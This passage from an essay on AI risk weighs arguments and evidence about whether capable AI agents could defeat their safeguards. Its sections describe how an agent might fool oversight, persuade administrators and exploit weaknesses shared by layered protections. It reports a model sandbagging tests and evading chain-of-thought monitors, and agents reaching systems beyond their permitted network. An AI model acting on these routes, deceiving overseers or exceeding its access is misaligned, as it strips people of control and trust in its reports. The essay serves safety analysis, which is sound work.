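The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

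So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to succeed without the models and 40% with them. Based on the actual results, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with the models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without, though this difference could be due to chance. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference, but a very large average effect is unlikely. The models often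 gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

A test on computers had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on questions and programming tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that information is not the main obstacle. It seems easier for a model to give someone a correct answer than to teach them to keep cells alive, which they may learn better by watching another person.

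The laboratory trial does not show that models are safe for this kind of misuse, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences or guide people better through images and video. The participants were also novices, who may not notice when a model is wrong. A trained biologist could correct the mistakes and might need help with only one step, so might benefit much more. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder.

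Developers had drawn more worrying conclusions from their own assessments. Toner quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Four leading developers had given similar warnings by the end of the summer in which the trial ran, and the trial's interval is too wide to rule out substantial help. The developers were deciding on precautions, so they could reasonably act on a possibility that the evidence had not confirmed. But their statements are weak evidence about how much a model would help a real attacker in the laboratory.

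### When to act on the weights

Phishing and most disinformation are poor targets for controls on the weights. Honest and dishonest users make the same requests, so a model would have to refuse a lot of ordinary work to prevent misuse. Email scanners already work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. Even if developers removed the ability to write phishing emails from all future models, existing models could still write them well.

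Exploit-writing calls for both kinds of defence in sequence. A developer can't easily remove the skill without making the model worse at programming, and defenders need it to find their own flaws. Keeping the weights private for some months while giving defenders early access lets them start fixing those flaws before attackers can use the model. After that, protection depends mainly on how many organisations have repaired their systems. Hospitals and small public agencies will probably need outside money and staff, since early access to a model is little use to an organisation with nobody to run it.

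The case for acting on the weights is much stronger for engineered pathogens. The most dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised, and few people have a legitimate need for it. Vaccines are slow, screening of DNA orders has gaps, and a single successful attack could kill enormous numbers of people. Hong and colleagues' trial is some evidence that novices currently pose limited danger, but developers have to decide whether to release a new model's weights before anyone can run a similar trial on it, and they cannot withdraw the weights afterwards. Screening would still be worth having because it also protects against people who don't use AI.

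Sexual images of children and of people who have not consented are another reason to act on the weights, since making the image is already a serious wrong. Developers can refuse to build models that produce such images, but open image models that can produce them are already in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues therefore look to laws and the platforms that host altered models and images.

Some ways of acting on the weights prevent misuse more reliably than aligning the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps mainly while people use it through the developer's own service. If a developer intends to publish the weights, or fears that someone will steal them, it would do better to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If that would ruin the model, the developer can keep the weights private and protect them from theft.

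## Whether a highly capable agent could defeat the surrounding safeguards

Every safeguard outside the weights depends on people, software, or both. A person who misuses a model has to get past these safeguards with human skill and whatever help the model provides. Step 4 of the argument concerns an agent that is itself the attacker and better than its overseers at the relevant skills. If step 4 is right, outside safeguards will get weaker as models improve, even if the weights never leave the developer's systems.

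### The argument from superior capability

Bostrom gave the best-known early version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI system with "superpowers" in areas such as strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technology research. While the system is weak, it behaves well because its developers would otherwise change it or switch it off, and it acts against them only when it expects to win. Bostrom thought one system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

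*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) focuses on AI systems that make plans, understand how influence over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Carlsmith's argument does not require that these systems be better at everything, that progress be sudden, or that a single system dominate. He points out that no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in how it is run.

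A highly capable agent could get past its overseers' safeguards by predicting what they test for. Carlsmith says that if developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. The agent could also persuade them that it is safe, or that they have solved the problem of deceptive AI when they haven't. If it had long-term aims, it might behave well for years after release, until some other crisis made acting against its overseers worth the risk.

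People might also give the agent much of the access it needed. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimps work for food and entertainment. If a pandemic began and the chimps could design a vaccine, people would face enormous pressure to use them. Companies and politicians would want their help too, and anyone who refused it would fall behind those who accepted. The chimps would gradually gain influence outside the laboratory without having to break out.

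Carlsmith calls early, catchable misbehaviour a "warning shot". His examples include breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorised access to resources, so the incidents of 2026 would count. He expects warning shots to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not alignment has improved, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts will fail. A year without incidents could therefore mean either that training had worked or that the agents had become more careful.

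Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go furthest, arguing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). A review in Lawfare quotes their comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would lose to weapons it could not have imagined, so on this view, our inability to say exactly how an AI would win is little reassurance.

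Proponents also stress that there may be only one try, whereas engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail. A passage reproduced in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* distinguishes the period when people can learn from an AI's failures from the period when a failure kills them. Safety methods developed in the first period have to work in the second, even if progress between the two is gradual. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this problem to the loss of the Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. Controllers lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, and nobody could go and fix it.

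Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He asks the reader to picture a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Carlsmith himself is much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. He gave a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true:

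1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

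0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The fifth number is the most relevant to safeguards. Even after damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, Carlsmith thought people were more likely than not to contain the problem. He has since raised his overall figure to more than 10%. He warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. When he tried lower and higher guesses for each claim, the overall figure ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

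### Layers against an adversary

The usual answer to imperfect safeguards is to use several. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, recommends this in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, using the common comparison to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up.

The numbers in the rest of this passage are invented, to show how the reasoning works. Suppose an agent faces five layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all five is:

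0.1^5 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Now add a 5% chance that the agent has a single ability that defeats every layer. For example, all five might run on software with the same undiscovered flaw, or report to the same manager, whom the agent can deceive. The chance of failure becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The second figure is about 5,000 times the first. A sixth layer of the same kind would cut the first from one in 100,000 to one in a million but leave the second at about 5%. Independent layers work well against accidents, but an adversary that gets past one layer looks for a weak point in the next, so most of the risk comes from weaknesses the layers share.

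Even without a common weakness, enough attempts would probably succeed in the end. Over 100,000 independent attempts at the lower rate, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once could reach that number quickly if the agents were disposed to try.

This last calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that staff will notice and shut down every copy of the agent for good. The chance that it ever succeeds is then:

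0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0001, or one in 10,000

Detection therefore adds far more protection than another barrier would. Barak, writing about human misuse, ranks detection above prevention for a similar reason. A person needs to succeed only once to get a forbidden answer, but has to evade detection every time to stay hidden. However, an agent that can tell which attempts would fail might never make them. It might also persuade people not to shut it down, or hide the evidence. The value of the layers of safeguards therefore depends on how well an agent can persuade people and evade monitoring.

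### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

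The models shifted opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. They beat the best performers from a large persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

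Most of the advantage seems to have come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This let it make roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

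A company could help overseers by limiting how much, and how fast, an agent writes to the people who approve its actions. But this would make the agent less useful, since much of its value comes from producing more than a person could. And in the experiment, the limit only brought the AI down to the level of some of the world's best debaters.

The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically about ten months later. An agent that needed its overseers' trust for a year would have to keep earning it. But some decisions require agreement only once. If an agent persuades an administrator to give it a password, the administrator's later doubts may not matter.

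Still, an overseer is in a very different position from these participants, who were discussing policy with a stranger and had little to lose. An engineer deciding whether to give an agent more access knows that it is an AI, can ask colleagues, and may have rules against granting that access. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system might influence the people who audit it, but they did not test this. Their results make it hard to argue that experts will always be more persuasive than models, but don't show that a model can talk a trained and suspicious person into something harmful.

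### Breaking software and avoiding monitors

The evidence on software is more direct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra classes the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the company's first model to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, whether from misuse or misalignment. It also encrypts saved versions of the model and checks new ones for misalignment before staff can use them.

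Developers also have a limited way to monitor their models' reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Plans to cheat often appear there, and another program can detect them and raise an alarm. This safeguard depends on the model continuing to write its reasoning in a form that people and monitoring software can follow.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI's overview, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and on some sabotage tasks it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal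 monitors.

OpenAI had mostly told Astra to evade its monitors in these tests, so the results show that it can but are little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted. The company found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, which suggests that Astra may only be able to conceal fairly simple plans. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

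Together, the two findings leave it unclear whether there are fewer flags because the model behaves better or because the monitors miss more. OpenAI has other evidence that the model behaves better, such as tests of whether it respects security limits, but AISI's results on supply-chain attacks are evidence against this. OpenAI says that it needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Until it has them, chain-of-thought monitoring, an important safeguard, may be getting less reliable as the model becomes more capable.

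Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. The model can then do more of its work in internal numbers, which people can't read like text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the chief scientist of Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard. Such a loss of oversight would be partly a choice, since developers could decide not to build models this way, though competition makes that harder.

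### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models will become more capable but deny that this will automatically make them powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that humans became powerful through tools rather than raw intelligence. A modern surgeon has much the same brain as people had a thousand years ago but can do things that none of them could. People will also have AI as a tool, so comparing a future AI with an unaided human is misleading.

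Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence confuses capability with power. Capability is what a system can do, for instance in a test. Power is its ability to change the world to suit its aims, which also depends on money, access, equipment and people's cooperation. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, describes this distinction as central to the disagreement. People who fear superintelligence treat more capable models as more powerful, or as certain to become so, while Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can keep a capable system from gaining power.

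Many safeguards exist besides alignment and human approval of each action. Under "least privilege", a program gets only the permissions its task requires. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when some measurement leaves its normal range, much as stock exchanges pause trading during a crash. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software meets a specification. Other safeguards include auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. Some of these don't require anyone to understand the AI's goals. A circuit breaker that stops all payments above a certain amount works the same way whether the payment comes from a bug, a thief or a scheming agent.

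Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience for dealing with catastrophic risks, calling it "the overarching approach" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They oppose trying to confine advanced AI to a few organisations because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They also argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse.

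Capability and power are different, and writers on AI risk sometimes infer power from capability too quickly. Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He says that it is far from trivial for an agent that seeks power to get it, and that an agent that can beat the best individual can't necessarily beat the best organisations with the best technology. An agent might need money, computers, factories or laboratories, and many of these would be hard to hide.

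But the distinction offers less protection if people give capable systems power because they benefit from doing so, as in Carlsmith's story about the chimpanzees. An agent may also take access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents had permission to use an isolated test network and ended up inside another company's systems. Least privilege limits what an agent may do, but software enforces that limit, and finding flaws in software is one of the skills in which models have improved most. Resilience has a similar weakness. Backups and spare supplies help a society recover from nearly any attack, but only if people are still in charge of the recovery.

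Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that they understate AI's impact. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues counts somewhat against the persuasion prediction, since participants gave away real money and the AI was competing with professionals. But the sum was at most £1, many people are glad to give to charity, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The study therefore doesn't refute the prediction in its strict form, though the prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

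Narayanan and Kapoor also see no need to picture a world further ahead than the one they describe, because they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. If they are wrong about this, much of their reassurance no longer holds.

### Relative power

Barak has a different reply. He expects AI to surpass people in more and more areas within a few years, but he still thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

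Barak argues that no fixed level of intelligence makes a misaligned AI fatal, because the danger depends on its strength relative to others. His example is North Korea, which has a hostile leader and, by the estimates he cites, more than 50 nuclear bombs. Transported 200 years into the past, it might have ruled the world, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. His argument applies to a world with many superintelligences, and he concedes that if there were only one and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed".

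To make this more precise, he suggests treating intelligence roughly as a quantity of computing power. Some of it will go to attackers, some to defenders and some to ordinary business. At present, societies stay fairly safe because they spend much more on defence, policing and other protection than criminals and hostile states spend on attack. The condition for the same to hold with AI is roughly:

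defenders' computing × its effectiveness > attackers' computing × its effectiveness

If defenders had 20 times as much computing as attackers, they would stay ahead unless each unit of computing used for attack could offset more than 20 units used for defence. Barak accepts that AI may help attackers more than defenders, but he doubts that this advantage is unlimited. He also thinks the difficulty of an attack grows faster than its size. Killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks, so killing everyone would be extremely difficult.

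He is also not convinced that attackers are mainly short of intelligence. He thinks that better intelligence before attacks such as Pearl Harbor and 11 September 2001 would have helped the defenders most, and that the attackers might have called off the attacks if they had foreseen the results. He rejects Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the claim that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. He argues that if most superintelligent systems are aligned, they will discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare.

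The North Korean comparison is only partly reassuring, because other countries have contained North Korea without disarming it. Its leaders are also no cleverer than their opponents, and they have a country to lose if they start a war. An AI with copies in many places might be harder to threaten. Carlsmith considers a future in which people share the world with misaligned systems they can't remove. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and he doubts that the coexistence would last. Biology is another problem for Barak's argument, since a pathogen may spread long before a vaccine exists, however much computing the defenders have.

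Barak's reply still depends on alignment, because the defenders in his inequality are mostly aligned AI systems. He shows, at most, that a society could tolerate some misaligned ones.

### Three assumptions that divide the two sides

Much of the dispute depends on how large the gap in ability could get. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts a fictional scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI releases a seemingly mild virus that later causes hundreds of rare cancers, so people turn to the AI for cures. An agent would need extraordinary knowledge of the human body to plan this. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects that some systems may be too complex for any intelligence to predict. It finds a tension in the book, which accepts that nobody could have predicted the details of evolution but expects an AI to design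 new forms of life easily.

This objection seems strong for biology and for the behaviour of whole societies, where an agent would probably have to experiment, and experiments take time and can attract attention. It is weaker for software, because an agent can copy a program and attack the copy thousands of times in private. So a moderately superhuman agent might defeat a computer barrier long before it could design a pathogen, and safeguards that rely on slow physical processes may last longer than those that exist only in code.

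Speed matters because most safeguards improve through experience. Carlsmith argues that accidents lead to recalls, laws and better practice. For example, accidents made several countries cut back sharply on nuclear power. This process works only if there is time between the first serious failure and the first one that people can't reverse. In a discussion of *The Problem*, a LessWrong essay on the danger of superintelligence, one commenter estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. The figure is one person's judgement, but it is plausible that such work would reduce the risk.

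Gradual progress might also let people use each generation of AI to align the next. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that people would then need to align only systems not much more intelligent than themselves, and those systems could build slightly more capable successors that they could trust. But a mistake early in the chain could pass to every later model. Carlsmith adds that more time helps only if companies and governments use it. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, yet emissions are still a problem.

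The most important assumption is probably that defenders will have AI of comparable ability that they can trust. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, relied on something like this in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* summarises his case that defensive technology would make it "far from a slam dunk" for an AI to kill everyone through biology, hacking or persuasion. It replies that AI would also be developing all those defences, and that the best AI systems in the scenario are on the same side. If a particular defence would hinder them, they could fail to produce it.

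Whether the defending AIs would all stay on the same side depends partly on how many different models there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders have 95 units of computing power and attackers have 5, but 80 of the defenders' units run copies of one model. If that model has a hidden tendency to side with the attackers in a crisis, the defenders would be left with 15 units against 85. The copies would not need to plan this together, because they have the same weights and might respond to the same situation in the same way. Using models from several developers would reduce the danger, though perhaps not by much if the developers all use similar training methods.

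## Why model-level alignment would be necessary and why it is not enough

A hidden tendency in the defenders' own models could undo most other protections. Step 5 of the argument claims that alignment is necessary for people to be safe, but not that it is enough by itself. Even the claim that it is necessary holds only under certain conditions.

### When alignment is necessary

The chance that a model causes a catastrophe on its own initiative is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Alignment reduces the first and outside safeguards reduce the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that a society will accept a risk of one in 1,000 from an agent. If the agent would beat its safeguards nine times out of ten, the chance that it tries must be no more than one in 900. If the safeguards would stop all but one attempt in 10,000, alignment would be useful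 but not necessary, because even an agent that was certain to try would be within the limit.

So step 5 follows only for models that can defeat their safeguards, and those who distinguish capability from power doubt that there will be any. Step 5 also requires somebody to build such a model, leave the dangerous capability in it and let it act as an agent, choosing actions to bring about some outcome. If all these conditions hold, the conclusion is close to true by definition, because when nothing outside an agent can stop it, people are safe only if it doesn't try to harm them.

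This requires only fairly weak alignment. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that humanity could survive alongside AI systems that were indifferent to it, perhaps because they cared only about obscure mathematics. But they doubt that indifference would last. Most goals require scarce resources, and an indifferent system might still resist people's attempts to control it. If a system did leave humanity alone, AI companies would build another that they could use.

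### Doing without alignment

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity could avoid being destroyed by very powerful AI. Scientists may fail to produce it, people may ban it, its goals may give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable systems that have a goal of destroying it. Any one would be enough, so alignment, the third, is not strictly necessary. Its importance depends on how likely the other three are to work.

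A ban would have to overcome disagreement about the danger and a race in which each developer gains by continuing while everyone shares the risk. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents could help, as the Hindenburg disaster helped end airship development. Such an accident would have to be clearly the fault of an AI system and hard to prevent by adjusting that system. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 met the first condition better than the second, since OpenAI responded by changing its training and security. A ban would also have to last. Carlsmith writes in his notes for *What is it to solve the alignment problem* that unless people prevent superintelligent agents from ever being built, they will eventually either handle such agents or fail to.

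Carlsmith uses "handling" for a particular situation. In the later essay, Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, imagines that people have built superintelligent agents but can use them safely only for certain tasks, such as mathematical research, or in very restrictive environments. This relies on oversight, which becomes more demanding the longer it has to work. To keep the total chance of failure over 1,000 years below 10%, the annual chance would have to stay below about one in 9,500:

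1 − (1 − 1/9,500)^1,000 ≈ 0.10

Over 20 years, one in 190 would be enough. Oversight is therefore much more plausible as a temporary measure than as a permanent one. Cappelen and colleagues are considering the longer period, and they expect researchers to keep building more powerful systems as long as the existing ones seem safe. In a reply to critics, they also doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than humans.

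Developers could instead remove the dangerous capability. This is promising for knowledge of pathogens, but an agent would defeat its safeguards with programming, planning and persuasion, skills that customers pay for. Developers would also find it hard to prove that an ability is missing. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) questions how strong such a proof could be when nobody fully understands a model with millions or billions of weights.

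### An AI that explains but does not act

A more ambitious alternative is to build AI that knows a great deal but pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If a researcher asked whether a drug would work, the system might put the chance at 70% and give its reasons. It would have no preference about whether the drug worked. Bengio and colleagues think training models to imitate people or maximise rewards, as developers do now, can lead to deception and self-preservation.

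A system trained to make accurate predictions could still develop goals, because its predictions can influence what happens. For example, predicting that a candidate will win may change how people vote, and the system could learn to use this influence to make its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of the effects of the system's answers on the world. They would also have the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no influence. The training objective has a single best solution, so they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution and make it safer. But they cite evidence that current models become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

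Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm, and software would apply a rule:

allow the action only if *P*(harm | action, situation) < the accepted limit

If the limit were 0.1% and the guardrail estimated a 2% chance that an action would damage outside computers, the software would block it. People could then use the agent without being sure of its goals, but they would have to trust the guardrail, whose honesty would depend on its own weights. This may be an improvement if honest prediction is easier to train than good behaviour. McDermid and colleagues warn that when one AI is used to check another, both may fail in the same way, especially if they were trained on the same data.

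The proposal is a research plan, and much of it concerns how to stop goals from emerging anyway. Someone who obtained the weights could also build an agent around the model by repeatedly asking it which step would best advance some aim, carrying out that step and reporting the result. The system would then have goals even though the model still had none. Bengio and colleagues accept that some people may deliberately release dangerous agents, for profit or because they want AI to replace humanity.

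Carlsmith lists other substitutes, including agents that care only about the short term and technologically enhanced human thinking, but he notes these may be slower or more expensive. Such alternatives can make alignment unnecessary for a particular model, but they don't protect people from a rival developer's models. Society could do without alignment only if every developer able to build a sufficiently dangerous agent used an alternative.

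### What alignment achieves on each route

The argument treats release, theft and self-directed action as routes to the same conclusion, but alignment does very different things against each.

| Route | What alignment achieves | What it leaves open | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | People who leave the weights unchanged get a model that seldom cheats or oversteps | Anyone can train the alignment away, deliberately or by accident | Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training, widening access in stages, downstream defences |
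| Theft | The stolen copy starts out well behaved, so it is less likely to act against the thief or others on its own initiative | The thief can retrain it and run it unsupervised | Security for the weights, downstream defences |
| Distillation | Fairly little, because a rival can copy skills without copying good tendencies | The rival chooses the new model's safeguards | Limits on accounts, monitoring, rules that bind every developer |
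| Self-directed copying | The model does not try to leave, even if it could | Training may fail, or tests may miss the situation in which it would try | Limits on outgoing data, monitoring, a reliable way to shut it down |
| Defeating safeguards from inside | It may be the last protection against an agent more capable than its overseers | An agent can still misunderstand its situation or serve someone with bad aims | Isolation, narrow permissions, human approval of important actions |

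Alignment is most useful in the last two rows because the developer holds the weights and wants the model to stay aligned. After release or theft, the model stays aligned only as long as the new holder wants it to, so alignment is a weak protection against misuse in those cases. Aligning a model could still reduce theft indirectly, since a misaligned agent with access to the developer's network might help a thief.

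This makes step 5 narrower than it first appeared. A developer worried about its own agents needs alignment once those agents can get past its safeguards. If it were worried only about terrorists, it could, at least in principle, do without alignment by keeping the weights secure and filtering every request.

### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). Examining a single valve in a chemical plant may show how reliable it is, meaning how likely it is to meet its specification over time, but it can't show whether the plant is safe, because that depends on how the valve interacts with everything else. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that a component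 can be perfectly safe in one system and dangerous in another.

One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed although its parts worked as designed. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing, as specified, and shut down the engines too early. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have helped, because nobody had accounted for how they would interact.

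Anthropic's accidental attacks on three companies partly fit this pattern. A well-aligned model might have stopped after encountering evidence that the targets were real. But alignment alone could not have revealed that the network was misconfigured, and a correctly configured network would have prevented the harm regardless of what the model inferred.

Dulac and colleagues are also sceptical of adding more and more barriers. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in a Michigan reactor for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. Dulac and colleagues prefer to eliminate the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Leveson's methods to AI, also treats eliminating the hazard as the best kind of safety measure. By that standard, leaving dangerous knowledge out of a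 model or never connecting an agent to the internet would be better than adding another filter. System-safety engineering may therefore support the alternatives to alignment more strongly than it supports safeguards around a dangerous model.

The model still matters, however. McDermid and colleagues distinguish "downstream" safety, which concerns a product in its setting, from "upstream" safety, which concerns a model's general abilities. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses with frail people, while in a factory the priority may be to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. But a safe design also needs some components of very high integrity. Engineers give special attention to "particular risks", failures whose effects spread well beyond one part. When an aircraft engine breaks apart, the debris can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and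 colleagues suggest treating the escape of model weights in a similar way. Their position is quite close to the case that weights carry catastrophic risk, since they accept that most risk depends on the setting but single out the weights as a danger in many settings.

Some people in AI safety take the system view further and say that there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications, except perhaps where training has produced goals inside the model. The rule seems right for valves, which don't behave better during an inspection than in use or look for a way around an obstacle. A model with its own goals might do both, so the exception covers exactly the models that step 5 is about. It covers few current models, if any, if an inner goal has to be a settled aim, but several if a tendency to get around obstacles is enough.

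Leveson's methods can help find dangerous interactions before an accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used one of these methods to find defects in a service. Fixing those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the method examines a system from the outside, and the paper treats what happens inside a frontier model as a separate field of research. Analysts could miss a dangerous interaction if they did not know about a hidden tendency in the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that as such an analysis becomes more detailed, people may more easily mistake passing it for being safe.

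### Aligned models and people without influence

A model can also do exactly what someone wants and still contribute to a catastrophe. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, asks what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times more intelligent, which is roughly what giving everyone a very capable model aligned with its user would mean. Many people would exploit weaknesses in laws and customs that survive only because nobody has been clever enough to use them. If a single executive woke up a million times more intelligent, which corresponds to a model aligned with its developer, power would become extremely concentrated.

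Krueger also thinks that partial progress on alignment could increase the danger. A badly aligned model is not useful, so nobody has much reason to use it. As alignment improves, the model becomes useful enough to sell before it becomes trustworthy, a stage Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". Suppose a company could earn a billion dollars from a system that had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but the company receives all the revenue and bears almost none of the risk. If companies deployed about 700,000 such systems and the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would be roughly 50%. Competition may also discourage companies from using safer methods. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that some technical methods for getting agents to accept shutdown have a high "safety tax".

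The most developed argument that model-level alignment is not enough holds even if no model breaks a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who might refuse an order.

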